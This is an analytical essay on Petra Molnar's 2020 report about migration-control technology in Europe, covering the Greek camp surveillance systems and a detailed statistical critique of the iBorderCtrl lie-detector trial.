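# "Technological Testing Grounds": the 2020 report on migration technology in Europe

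## How the report came about and whom it interviewed (2018 to 2020)

*Technological Testing Grounds*, by Petra Molnar, is a report on the drones, fingerprint databases, lie detectors and decision-making software that states use to control migration, especially into Europe. Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, published it in November 2020 with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Toronto. Its central claim is that governments and companies try out risky new technology on refugees and other migrants because the rules protecting these people are weak and they have few ways to object. Molnar uses the term "people on the move" for refugees, asylum seekers, migrants without legal status and others crossing borders, since one person may pass through several of these legal categories.

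### Institutions and terms

Both publishers of the report, EDRi and the Refugee Law Lab, campaign openly. Ten privacy and civil-liberties organisations from seven EU countries founded EDRi in Berlin in June 2002, according to the press release *European Digital Rights launches* (2002). It had 42 member groups around the time Molnar joined, going by the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20*, and it pushes for stronger European laws on privacy and surveillance. The Refugee Law Lab is part of York's Centre for Refugee Studies and York's law school, Osgoode Hall. It builds data sets on asylum decisions and criticises the technology that governments use on migrants. Its *About Us* page describes this work as "research and advocacy".

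The report refers throughout to Frontex and Horizon 2020. Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, helps member states guard the EU's external borders. The EU set it up in 2004, and Frontex says it will eventually have a uniformed corps of 10,000 officers. Horizon 2020 was the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/1291* gives its budget as €74.3 billion. Most of that money went to work unrelated to borders, but some paid for border projects, including iBorderCtrl, a trial of an automated lie detector for travellers.

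Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, has run since 2003. When someone applies for asylum, or the authorities catch someone crossing a border irregularly, officials take the person's fingerprints and compare them with those stored by other countries. A match can show that the person has already applied elsewhere, which helps determine which country must examine the claim. Other countries may then send the person there. At the time of Molnar's research, the system held mainly fingerprints. According to the Council of the EU's *Eurodac* page, it has also stored facial images and identity details since 12 June 2026, and collection is mandatory from the age of six.

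Fingerprints and facial images are both biometrics, features of the body or of behaviour by which a machine can recognise a person. "Automated decision-making" is a looser term. Molnar uses it for any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human official, from a simple set of programmed rules for sorting visa applications to a neural network that scores faces for signs of lying. A drone whose pictures an officer watches on a screen does not fit easily with Molnar's statement that everything in the report relies on some aspect of automated decision-making. Because the term covers such different systems, evidence that one of them does harm is not evidence that another does.

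### From Canada to Brussels

The idea of the migrant as test subject came out of earlier work on Canada. *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018) examined the automated systems that the Canadian government had been introducing into immigration since at least 2014. These systems did some of immigration officials' work and helped them evaluate some immigrant and visitor applications. Announcements at the time suggested wider use, in decisions ranging from whether an application was complete to whether a marriage was "genuine" or a person was a "risk". The study drew on government statements, policies and drafts, and compared Canada with Australia and the United Kingdom. In February 2018, Gill and Molnar's institutions, the Citizen Lab and the International Human Rights Program at the University of Toronto, had filed 27 requests for government records. They were still waiting for answers when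 the study was published in September.

Without those records, the Canadian study could describe what such systems might do to people's rights in much more detail than what they had done. The International Human Rights Program's press release for the study, *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications* (2018), accordingly says that Canada's use of the tools "threatens to create a laboratory for high-risk experiments". The 2020 report drops "threatens to" and has a section headed "A Human Laboratory of High Risk Experiments", with a note in which Molnar thanks Lex Gill for the image. It also repeats several of the Canadian recommendations, including a freeze on new systems and an independent oversight body.

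Gill and Molnar had already given a reason to look beyond Canada. "Technology travels", they wrote in a passage that the university reprinted in *Excerpts from "Bots at the Gate"*, because one country's decision to adopt a tool can set an example for others. A fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made it possible to follow the technology to Europe. The foundation places fellows with civil-society groups for about a year. In its notice for the 2019–20 round, EDRi asked for skills in data analysis, technical issues and "grassroots advocacy and digital campaigning". The fellow would work with its policy team, alongside the senior adviser Diego Naranjo, who later became one of the report's editors.

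Molnar started at EDRi on 1 October 2019. A few days earlier, in EDRi's *Mozilla Fellow Petra Molnar joins us to work on AI & discrimination* (2019), she had described the plan as an "ethnographic project and accompanying advocacy campaign", meaning that the research would involve spending time with the people concerned. The post already contains much of the report's argument. She wrote that most of these experiments fail to account for their effects on human lives and rights. Her examples included lie detectors at European airports and the wrongful deportation of 7,000 foreign students after an algorithm flagged them for cheating in a language test, both of which reappear in the report. The view and the campaign were therefore in place before the fieldwork began. Plenty of good research starts from a strong view, but interviews gathered to support a campaign are more likely to illustrate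 its thesis than to challenge it.

### The companion report at the United Nations

Molnar's report was launched together with one by E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies. Achiume (2020) addressed *Report of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination* to the UN General Assembly as document A/75/590, dated 10 November 2020, the day of the launch.

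Achiume argues that borders need separate treatment because non-citizens have fewer legal protections against the state almost everywhere, and because governments keep wide powers at the border that courts often cannot review. Achiume then applies the law on racial discrimination, which covers unequal effects as well as hostile intent. Germany's federal migration office, for example, uses a program to convert Arabic names into the Latin alphabet. It succeeds with 85 to 90 per cent of names from Iraq and Syria, but with only 35 per cent of names from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. This puts Moroccan applicants at a disadvantage even if there is no hostile intent.

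The UN report also covers much more ground, from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to DNA collection in American immigration custody, and it draws on written submissions from outside groups. One submission, from the German civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, describes how the migration office searches asylum seekers' phones to check what they say about their identity and origin. In 2018 and 2019 officials successfully read out 21,505 phones, and in about 118 cases, or 0.55 per cent, the data contradicted the applicant. The low rate suggests that the searches achieved little, although most of the reports contained too little information to use, so it does not prove that the other applicants told the truth. Achiume's demands are broader than Molnar's in places. She calls for a moratorium on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology as well as its use, and for mandatory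 checks for discrimination at the UN's own refugee and migration agencies.

Where the two reports agree, they provide one body of evidence rather than independent confirmation. Achiume cites Molnar on Frontex's drones, in nearly the same words, and cites *Bots at the Gate* on Canada. Molnar cites Achiume for the claim that racism is embedded in migration technology. The Promise Institute for Human Rights at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped to fund Molnar's report and hosted expert meetings for Achiume's.

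### The interviews

Molnar's study was meant to run for a year from October 2019. The pandemic arrived about halfway through, and in-person research became possible only in the summer of 2020. Over that summer and early autumn, Molnar interviewed more than 40 people on the move, in Brussels and at several places in Greece, chiefly the island of Lesvos. Molnar also held 35 meetings and interviews with NGOs, academics, officials and companies, and did a large amount of desk research. Many of the report's 157 notes cite news stories and NGO publications. The report gives all the migrants invented names for their safety. Oddly, it quotes nobody from the 35 meetings, so it leaves out any defence of these systems that officials or companies may have given Molnar.

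The Brussels interviews took place at L'Autre Caserne, a squat near a main railway station. Activists housed people without papers there, and on a Sunday afternoon more than thirty of these residents, mostly Eritreans and Ethiopians, met to share snacks and stories. A resident in his forties whom Molnar calls Amari was the Amharic interpreter.

Negasi, an Ethiopian in his twenties, gave the most concrete account. He had applied for asylum in Germany and later moved to Belgium, where police found him sleeping in a park and took his fingerprints. The prints set off an alert in Eurodac, and Belgium jailed him for 30 days and then deported him to Germany. He later returned to Belgium. He said he had not felt free to refuse the fingerprinting because the police had handcuffed him first, and he described officers hitting and kicking him. Some of his friends had burned off their fingerprints to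 avoid a match. Negasi thought this was pointless because people the authorities cannot identify usually spend longer in detention.

Molnar cites no police or asylum file for Negasi's account. The dates are also a little off, probably because of rounding, since five years in Nuremberg and two in Belgium would put him in Europe in 2013, a year before the sea crossing that brought him there. The core of the account is quite believable, because Eurodac exists to find earlier asylum claims in other countries. But this makes the case an awkward fit for a report about experiments, because Negasi is complaining about the policemen and a routine system that worked and had been running under EU law for 17 years.

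Others spoke more about how the technology made them feel than about events. Kaleb, who had not seen his wife for four years, said he felt "like a piece of meat without a life, just fingerprints and eye scans". A young woman, Eshe, said that "their computers are making decisions for us". Amari made people in the room laugh with a line about Europe sending flying computers instead of asylum.

The report opens with its most quoted remark: "We are Black and border guards hate us. Their computers hate us too." Molnar attributes it to Adissu, a man living in Brussels without immigration status, and EDRi's *Booklet*, the web page for the launch, adds that he was a young Eritrean and that the interview took place in July 2020. In the report's account of the gathering, almost the same sentence appears without a name, as part of a heated group discussion. There the speaker says "the police", and Molnar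 inserts "border guards" after it to explain. Molnar was in the room and may well have understood him correctly, but the officials this household dealt with were the Belgian police, who had come to the building several times in the preceding weeks. The conversation had turned to lie detectors and drones, but nobody Molnar quotes from that afternoon describes having faced a lie detector. The remark is good evidence of how little these people trusted the authorities and, by extension, their machines, but it is almost no evidence that any particular system treats Black travellers worse.

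The interviews from that house are also a poor guide to how often something happens, because people whom the asylum system had turned away, or who had given up on it, were much more likely to live there than people it had served tolerably well. The report does not break down its forty-odd interviews by place, so it is unclear how many took place that afternoon. Many residents also did not know which technologies they had encountered on their journeys, so they could say little about the effects.

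I would not dismiss the interviews on that account, though.

There is no register of undocumented people from which to draw a proper sample, and no official statistics record burnt fingertips. Researchers have to talk to people to learn that such things happen. The residents' ignorance of the systems is also informative, because people who do not know that software played a part in a decision cannot challenge it. Molnar makes this point about discrimination in particular.

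The editors did little to add an opposing view. Naranjo and Sarah Chander of EDRi edited the report with people from Statewatch, Privacy International and Homo Digitalis, all EDRi members that campaign on surveillance. Homo Digitalis had already petitioned the Greek parliament about iBorderCtrl. Three academics reviewed the text, including one from the Refugee Law Lab, which co-published the report.

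Molnar is fairly modest about the report, calling it "initial analysis and reflections" and the starting point of a project lasting several years. EDRi was bolder on its launch page, describing the report as "based on over 40 conversations" and as showing that much of the innovation in migration technology lacks adequate governance. Conversations with migrants cannot establish a lack of governance, so that claim depends on what the desk research found about each system in laws, contracts and news reports.

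## What the report says about Europe's borders, and how it has held up

EDRi supports its claim that nobody properly governs migration technology by explaining why governments would try it on migrants first. No set of international rules covers technology in migration control, and Molnar considers the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, too narrow for systems that involve several countries and private companies. Immigration officials also have wide discretion. Two of them can read the same file and reach opposite decisions, so an applicant will find it hard to show that a program changed the outcome. Companies build many of the systems and treat the code and training data as trade secrets, and rights that a person could enforce against a ministry may not bind its supplier. The people affected usually have little money and weaker legal protection than citizens. Together, these conditions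 let a government try technology at the border that it could not try on its own voters.

This is a sensible account of an incentive, but Molnar also calls the creation of these legal gaps "very deliberate". The supporting note cites an opinion piece on coronavirus surveillance that she wrote with her editor Naranjo, and no official or policy document. The claim that governments take advantage of gaps they find is much easier to defend, and it is enough to support the rest of the argument.

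Molnar also asks why the money goes into catching travellers who lie rather than border guards who are racist, and into speeding up deportation rather than finding applications that were wrongly refused. The same software could often do either job, so it matters a good deal who commissions it, and refugees commission none of it.

### Before, at and beyond the border

The report's examples follow a traveller's journey. Drones that Frontex has tested over the Mediterranean and the Aegean are used before the traveller reaches the border, as ROBORDER would be. ROBORDER is a Horizon 2020 project to build a border patrol of aerial, ground, surface and underwater robots that work alone or in swarms. Molnar's description of it comes from the project's website and states what the developers hoped to build. The report contains no evidence that the swarms worked.

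Refugees in Jordan already had to have their irises scanned to get food, and Molnar reasonably doubts that anyone can freely consent on those terms. Phone searches were also routine in some places. Laws in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Norway, the United Kingdom and Belgium allowed officials to seize the phones of asylum or migration applicants and extract data from them. Molnar objects that applicants are not necessarily lying when the data on their phones does not match their story. Privacy International's guide *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) explains that the phone may be second-hand or shared. The guide draws on a 2022 survey in which immigration lawyers and campaigners reported that authorities also use phone data to prosecute people for smuggling and to monitor groups that help migrants.

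At the border, the main examples are iBorderCtrl and AVATAR, a similar screening kiosk that Canada and Romania tested. Molnar objects to both because people from different cultures show emotion differently and trauma damages memory, so a truthful refugee may look evasive.

Beyond the border, officials use software to help decide who gets a visa, who is detained and whose account of their origins to believe. Examples include Canada's automated processing, German software that guesses an asylum seeker's origin from dialect, and a risk-assessment tool that the American immigration service altered to recommend detention automatically. The American tool strongly supports Molnar's argument because officials changed it to produce the answer they wanted, and the people detained had no way of knowing.

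The British example is less accurate. Molnar writes that the UK had planned to use visa algorithms and that opponents "successfully challenged" them in court, citing an October 2019 newspaper article about rights groups' claims. The Home Office had actually been using its tool, which sorted applicants partly by nationality, for about five years before dropping it in August 2020. The campaigners won, but because no court had ruled, there was no judgment that other applicants could rely on.

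The report includes a few examples that are not border technology. It cites a Stanford algorithm that tried to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs, because a hostile state might one day use something like it, and virus-killing robots, because governments might use them against migrants. Molnar acknowledges that these uses are hypothetical, but including them makes the list of experiments look longer than it is.

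### The rights at stake

Molnar's legal analysis covers life and liberty, equality, privacy and fair procedure. On equality, Molnar argues that officials already rely on their impressions to decide whether a refugee is truthful or a marriage is genuine, and that software trained on those decisions can repeat their bias. The burden of proving discrimination falls on the applicant. Molnar also wants privacy protections to cover both the data a system receives and what it infers about people, since a harmless-looking pattern can stand in for race or gender.

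The report's gravest claim, which concerns the right to life, is that border policies using new surveillance technology "have actually doubled migrant deaths" along the US–Mexico border. Molnar predicts a similar rise in drownings off Europe. The source is an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, by the geographers Geoffrey Boyce, Samuel Chambers and Sarah Launius. With a fourth author, they had also published a study of one busy corridor in southern Arizona in the *Journal of Borderlands Studies*. They modelled how much energy a person would use crossing the terrain and compared the results with the locations of surveillance equipment and recovered human remains. The three measures were significantly correlated, which suggests that migrants took harder routes to avoid surveillance.

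This supports the other half of Molnar's sentence, that surveillance pushed people into more dangerous terrain. It does not show that surveillance doubled deaths, because the study measured where people died and did not separate the effect of the towers from that of fences, patrols or the number of people crossing. More people very probably do die on harder routes, but the factor of two cannot be applied to the Aegean, where the dangers are quite different.

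Molnar says fair procedure includes the rights to be heard, to have an impartial decision-maker, to receive reasons and to appeal. She also worries about automation bias, the tendency of officials to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement. The report's most striking example is the claim, footnoted to a news story in The Independent, that the UK wrongly deported 7,000 students because "a faulty algorithm" accused them of cheating in an English test.

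The scandal was real, but much of the sentence describing it is wrong. After the BBC exposed cheating at test centres in 2014, the American testing company ETS ran voice-recognition software over its recordings to find people who had sat the test for others, and human listeners then checked the matches. The company classed 97 per cent of some 58,000 tests taken in Britain as invalid or questionable. In 2019 Britain's National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the government had forcibly removed about 2,500 people and that some 7,200 more had left after officials told them they had to. It did not establish how many of them were innocent, but thought some probably were.

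The figure of 7,000 wrongful cases appears to come from a press estimate, which applied a 20 per cent error rate for the software to about 35,000 cancelled visas. The figure does not account for the human listeners who were there to catch such errors, and it counts cancelled visas as deportations. Tribunals have not settled the matter in Molnar's favour either. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, sharply criticised the government's evidence, but in 2022, two years after the report, it held that the evidence was strong enough to require an answer from anyone the company had accused. The report's point about procedure still holds, however accurate the software was, because many students could at first appeal only from abroad and so had little chance to show that it had made a mistake.

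### Lesvos in 2020 and since

Molnar's main European case is Lesvos, which she visited after fire destroyed the Moria camp in September 2020. Moria was built for 3,000 people but at times held up to 20,000, according to *Europe's Broken Promise*, a November 2026 article by the American media collective Unicorn Riot. Greek authorities blamed residents for the fire. The research group Forensic Architecture later concluded that improvised wiring was the likelier cause, and a court acquitted four of the accused in 2025. In the days after the fire, thousands of people were stuck on a road without food or water, and police used tear gas on them. The authorities then moved them to a hastily built camp on an old shooting range, which held over 9,000 people when Molnar wrote.

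Most of the technology Molnar describes is outside that camp. New rules of October 2019 let the Greek police fly drones to monitor migration in border regions, and Homo Digitalis objected that the rules did not deal with data protection law. Police also used drones and cameras along the Evros, the river border with Turkey. In September 2020 Frontex announced a trial in Greece of an aerostat, a tethered balloon that carries sensors to watch the sea. Molnar describes barbed wire, police and a quarantine area inside the new camp, and residents who feared what screening might come next, but no automated system at work there. The chapter provides little evidence about 2020, but the residents' fears turned out to be well founded.

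In the summer of 2021 the Greek government's digital plan mentioned two systems for its asylum camps, Centaur and Hyperion. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's notice *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine and GDPR* describes what they do. Centaur monitors the camps on Lesvos, Chios, Samos, Leros and Kos, and the areas around them, with cameras, drones and algorithms that analyse movement. Hyperion controls the gates, where residents present a card with a radio chip and then a fingerprint. Camp employees and NGO workers have to do much the same, so the system does not single out people without power, although only the residents have to live behind the gates.

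The regulator fined the migration ministry €175,000 in Decision 13/2024, which the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, dates to 2 April 2024. According to EDRi's *Greek Ministry of Asylum and Migration face a record-breaking €175,000 fine*, €100,000 was for failing to properly study the risks to people's data before buying and installing the systems, and €75,000 was for poor cooperation. The ministry had sent the regulator confusing and contradictory papers and had refused to hand over contracts with its suppliers, claiming secrecy. It also failed to explain what Centaur did automatically, or whether the systems exchanged data with police databases.

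This is the best piece of evidence for Molnar's argument, and it came more than three years after the report. A government bought intrusive systems to use on asylum seekers, skipped the safeguards and hid the contracts. But this broke a law that already applied, which does not fit the picture of a border without rules. The problem was enforcement. The regulator had about 50 staff and a budget of €2.2 million, and it took over two years to reach a decision. Nobody living in the camps brought the case. EDRi credits the investigation to a complaint by Homo Digitalis and its partners, but the regulator writes that it learned of Centaur at the end of 2021, before their request arrived.

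The regulator gave the ministry three months to comply but did not order it to switch anything off. The ministry said it was considering a court challenge, and whether it met the deadline is unclear. Both systems have stayed in the government's plans. The peace organisation CPT (2025) expected them at Vastria, the new camp on Lesvos, and Legal Centre Lesvos' *The Border Industry in Lesvos* (2026) lists them as in use in the island's closed camps.

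The Legal Centre, which represents migrants and campaigns against the camps, also counted 554 contracts, worth €1.115 billion, between 289 contractors and either Frontex, Greek ministries or the EU's asylum agency. Over 80 per cent of the funds went to large companies or to groups that included one. This supports Molnar's point about private suppliers, but much of the spending was unrelated to experiments. For example, the centre links €371 million of equipment to pushbacks, in which officials force people back across a border before they can apply for asylum. That total includes boats, vehicles and ropes as well as surveillance.

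The build-up has been larger on the mainland. Solomon's *Greece a testing ground for smart surveillance technologies* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with three foreign partners, describes how Greece equipped the Evros border with a fence, long-range cameras, thermal sensors, drones and command centres. A €35.4 million EU-funded programme is now extending the model to the borders with North Macedonia and Albania, where the aim is to stop people leaving Greece for northern Europe. Greece expects the extension to be fully operational in 2027. The tender papers limit the storage of daytime footage to 15 days but set no explicit limit for thermal images. Greece is also building THORAX, a nearly €49 million system that combines radar, drone and sensor data from the army, police and coast guard and uses machine learning to flag threats.

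### How much of this is an experiment

Molnar uses "experiment" in two senses. One is a pilot, such as the Frontex balloon, which is a limited trial before anyone decides on routine use. The other is any new system whose effects on people nobody has checked. The difference matters because governments can deal with a bad pilot by stopping it, but they have to change the law to deal with a system they have relied on for twenty years.

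In *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) distinguish systems in use from those still being tested. Their literature review found three kinds of automated system in use at EU borders: biometric identity checks, risk assessment of travellers, and border monitoring. Only lie and emotion detectors are still at the testing stage. The EU's visa database, in operation since 2011, is not an experiment in the ordinary sense, and neither is Eurodac. Molnar would presumably answer that such databases are the foundation for newer tools, since the report describes them as "enabling infrastructure" for automated decisions. That is true and gives a reason to expect experiments, but it doesn't make the databases themselves experimental.

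Their survey also raises a difficulty that Molnar does not address. Automated gates use facial recognition on ordinary passengers at airports in Italy, Portugal and the Netherlands, and police units screen the booking data of everyone flying into the EU, including EU citizens. Governments have therefore used some of this technology on people with votes and lawyers, without much resistance, so weak rights cannot fully explain what happens at borders. Checking identity is also part of border officials' job, and EUobserver reports polls in which a strong majority of Greeks want tougher border protection. The EU also funds the technology. Theofanis Papadopoulos, who runs the Greek authority for EU migration funds, told Solomon that Brussels launches its funding calls with a "very specific orientation" towards AI and surveillance, and that member states follow.

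Still, trials do cluster where migrants arrive. European researchers and companies had tested more than a dozen projects at Greek borders by 2021, according to an Associated Press report carried in Proto Thema's *In post-pandemic Europe, migrants will face digital fortress* (2021). The Christian Science Monitor's *EU embraces 'digital barriers' to deter migrants* noted at the time that not all of them would become part of the new detection network. ROBORDER's results, however, fed into REACTION, a surveillance programme that Greece's migration ministry coordinates and that was due by the end of 2025.

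A trial can also become routine use while it is still running. In the summer of 2025 Frontex tested drones on Bulgaria's border with Turkey for 60 days, and the system alerted police to real people trying to cross. The European Commission holds that research pilots fall outside the full legal framework for deployed systems. Niovi Vavoula, a professor of cyber policy in Luxembourg, replies that once officials use a system on real people in a live operation, "we are past the purely testing research phase" and the exemption should lapse. Vavoula had joined the request to investigate the Greek camps and is not neutral, but the argument is sound, because a person whom police stop because of a drone is in the same position whether or not the drone is part of a research project. This is also the most useful form of the testing-ground argument, since it concerns a specific legal exemption that lawmakers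 could close.

Frontex and the Commission defend the technology on grounds of speed, security and rescue. Molnar accepts that automation may speed up decisions, which matters to people who wait years for one. A Greek border official told the Associated Press in 2021 that the task was to stop illegal entry and that this required modern equipment. Frontex told Solomon that the Bulgarian trial had contributed to "a visible reduction or temporary stop of criminal activities" and had comprehensive safeguards for fundamental rights. Solomon reports no figures for this effect, and the drone company bases its claim of success on what Bulgarian officials told it.

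Molnar's general reply is that the tools do not work as well as promised, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that they drive people onto deadlier routes, since a camera that fails to find anyone does not do that. Greek and EU officials say the Evros system does deter asylum seekers. If they are right, the objection to it has to be that some of the people it keeps out have a right to claim asylum. For lie detectors, it may be enough to object that they do not work.

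The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' claims and adds alarm. The term fits the report's passages that rely on ROBORDER's publicity, though Vinsel was not writing about Molnar. The camp systems are a partial answer to this criticism, because an installed system can do harm without being sophisticated. A fingerprint gate restricts people's movements even if the behaviour-analysis software beside it is useless.

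The strongest argument for border surveillance technology is that it can help rescue people. Hans Leijtens, the head of Frontex, has said that advanced technology can save lives that "otherwise may have been lost". A drone can spot a sinking boat, but rescue depends on how the people watching the screen respond. In June 2023 a fishing boat carrying hundreds of people from Libya sank inside Greece's search and rescue zone, in full view of Europe's surveillance systems. The Greek coast guard points out that it has rescued more than 268,000 people in over 6,500 incidents. But Solomon found that €600,000, or 0.07 per cent, of the EU money Greece receives for managing its borders was set aside for search and rescue.

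## The iBorderCtrl lie detector, from EU grant to court ruling (2016 to 2023)

iBorderCtrl is easier to judge than most of the systems in Molnar's report, because its developers published their method and results and a court later read the project's confidential papers. The EU paid about €4.5 million for it from Horizon 2020. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages such grants, signed the agreement in April 2016, and the project ran for three years from that September. The 13 partners included universities, technology companies and a Greek security research centre. The lie detector was only one part of the system. Other parts checked documents, fingerprints and faces, and a further program combined everything into a risk assessment.

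### How the system worked

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) described a screening that began at home. The traveller uploaded a passport image to a website, then answered questions from an avatar, a man in a navy blue uniform, while being filmed by a webcam. The website then issued a QR code to show at the border, where a guard scanned it with a tablet, took fingerprints, compared the traveller's face with the passport and saw a score out of 100. The system rated people as medium or high risk according to how many of their answers it had classed as false.

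O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) explain in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* how the software scored an answer. They built it on Silent Talker, an older lie detector from Manchester Metropolitan University. Neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame of video, then detect their state, such as a half-closed left eye. The program summarises how these states change over one second, or 30 frames, in 38 numbers. Most of these describe the eyes, the face and the angle of the head. The program discards any clip in which it cannot find the face and both eyes.

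A final network turns the 38 numbers into a score, *d*, between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive. The score for a whole answer, *D*, is the average over its *n* usable clips:

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The program classed an answer as truthful if *D* was −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it was +0.05 or higher, and unknown if it was in between. An average of 0.06, barely on the deceptive side of the scale, was therefore enough for an answer to count as a lie. The developers chose these thresholds by hand, using data from the same experiment in which they measured the system's accuracy.

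The developers trained the network on examples instead of specifying which movements indicate lying. They think that no single movement does, but that a network can learn combinations that do. They call these movements "microgestures" and distinguish them from the "micro-expressions" studied by the psychologist Paul Ekman, which are fleeting facial signs of emotion. They even say that research on micro-expressions is not persuasive evidence for using them at borders. This weakens the criticism that the system depends on Ekman's disputed theory, but Minkin and Brandner (2024) point out in *Borderline decisions?* that an earlier paper on Silent Talker borrowed his definition. They also concede that a disputed theory might not matter if the machine were accurate enough, so the case for the system depends on its accuracy.

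### The suitcase experiment

The developers recruited 32 people, 15 to tell the truth and 17 to lie. Everyone packed a suitcase with ordinary clothes and toiletries. The liars also received a false identity and an invented relative, and an assistant put a forbidden item in their perfume box. The item might be a test tube of supposedly infectious material, soap powder standing in for drugs, or seeds. Everyone then answered 13 questions from a still picture of the avatar, while a researcher behind the scenes chose when to play each question.

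The developers trained the software on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one lying, to see how well it worked on people who were not in its training data. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs.

| Test | Truthful person | Correct (%) | Lying person | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, white EU | 100 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 57 |
| 2 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 50 | Woman, white EU | 36 |
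| 3 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 50 | Woman, white EU | 100 |
| 4 | Man, white EU | 90 | Woman, white EU | 100 |
| 5 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 100 | Man, white EU | 10 |
| 6 | Man, white EU | 72 | Man, white EU | 100 |
| 7 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 100 | Woman, white EU | 100 |
| 8 | Woman, white EU | 38 | Woman, Asian/Arabic | 100 |
| 9 | Man, white EU | 80 | Man, white EU | 60 |
| Mean | | 75.56 | | 73.67 |

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, calculated standard deviations of 24 points for the truthful people and 34 for the liars. (Their text swaps the two means, but their table has them the right way round.) The averages are therefore a poor guide to how the software would treat any one person. It was right about five of the liars every time, but about another liar only 10 per cent of the time.

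If you average the results for the two people in each pair, eight of the nine tests come out above 50 per cent. The network had probably learned something, but it is less clear that it had learned to recognise lying. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, one of the 38 numbers was the person's gender. Seven of the ten women in the experiment lied, compared with ten of the 22 men, so a network could improve its accuracy by labelling women as liars more often than men.

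The results fit that explanation well. The only truthful woman in the nine tests had the worst result of any truthful person, and the software did much better on lying women (87 per cent on average) than on lying men (57 per cent). There were far too few participants to prove a bias, and the results show no similar gap between truthful white participants and truthful Asian or Arabic ones. The developers acknowledged that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have affected performance, and said they needed more people.

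They also reported a much higher accuracy of almost 97 per cent, but this figure is nearly worthless for predicting how the system would perform on a stranger. They pooled the clips from all 32 people, trained the network on most of them and tested it on the rest, so it had already seen other clips of everyone it was tested on. It could score well by recognising a face that it had already learned to label as a liar's. The clips also must have overlapped heavily, because there were 86,586 of them, each one second long. End to end, they would make about 45 minutes of video per person, far longer than thirteen short answers take. Many test clips therefore probably shared most of their frames with clips used in training.

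The developers explained this weakness themselves and had expected the high figure. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik put the figure at about 95 per cent because they mistook tests of ten network sizes for ten rounds of one test and averaged the results, but their objection still holds.

Even the figure of about 75 per cent comes from people acting out a lie in a laboratory, with little to lose if caught. It also isn't obviously better than what a trained person can do. Minkin and Brandner cite a study in which trained parole officers spotted lies with 77 per cent accuracy, while untrained people manage about 54 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but software meant to advise professionals should have to beat them on the same test before anyone buys it.

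### What the error rates would mean at a border

Most travellers presumably tell the truth, so even a fairly accurate test will produce many false positives (truthful people marked as liars). Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik work through an example in which 50 of 1,000 travellers are lying. They assume this base rate (the share of liars among the people screened) of 5 per cent because the project's public documents contain no information on how common lying at borders is.

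The software catches 73.66 per cent of the 50 liars, or about 37, and misses 13. It also wrongly flags 24.45 per cent of the 950 truthful travellers, or about 232. The chance that a flagged person is really lying is therefore:

37 / (37 + 232) ≈ 14%

About six in seven flags would be wrong. If one traveller in 1,000 were lying, 0.3 per cent of flags would be right. About a quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for a flag to be as likely right as wrong.

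Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik conclude that the tool is very unlikely to work in practice. Whether it would work depends on what guards use it for. If they picked 269 of the 1,000 travellers at random for extra questions, they would find about 13 liars, whereas the 269 flagged by the software would include 37. A busy guard might find that useful if the extra questions were brief and a flag did not count as evidence against anyone. But the project also promised to speed up border crossings, and taking aside more than a quarter of travellers would probably slow them down.

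The calculation also applies the accuracy figures to whole travellers, but the software classifies each answer separately. If it wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of truthful answers, an honest traveller who answered 16 questions could expect about four false flags.

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but it classed four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48. One person's result cannot establish an error rate, and the software may have changed since the experiment, but her result is about what one would expect from the published figures.

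### The trial and its defenders

The project's defenders answered such criticism mainly by saying that taking part was voluntary, that a human made the decision, and that the project was only research.

The project's website said that, because the test was voluntary, "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur". But consent does not prevent discrimination, because a test can make more mistakes with women or with some ethnic groups even when everyone has freely agreed to take it. It does matter ethically that nobody had to take part, but a voluntary trial provides little evidence of what would happen if the test became a routine part of entering the EU.

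A Hungarian policeman told the reporter that her result suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. The system did not normally show travellers their results, so she saw her score only after making a formal request under data protection law. A traveller turned away by a guard might never learn that the lie detector had contributed to the decision.

The REA argued that the project was testing technology in controlled conditions and was not meant to produce a working system with real customers. It also told the court that only border guards and project staff could take part in the pilots. The Intercept's reporter was neither, and was about to cross a real border. Patrick Breyer, the German politician who had sued for the project's documents, submitted web pages to show that the pilots were open to others. The court admitted the pages as evidence but did not settle the point.

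Molnar's report places the pilots at airports, which seems to be a mistake. O'Shea and colleagues describe the aim as faster and more thorough checks on non-EU nationals at land borders, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik say the pilots were at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The only known test by an outsider also took place at a land crossing. None of this is an official list of sites, but all of it suggests that the pilots were at land borders. The confusion is understandable, because the suitcase experiment imitated airport security and The Intercept's article begins with a traveller on the way to an airport.

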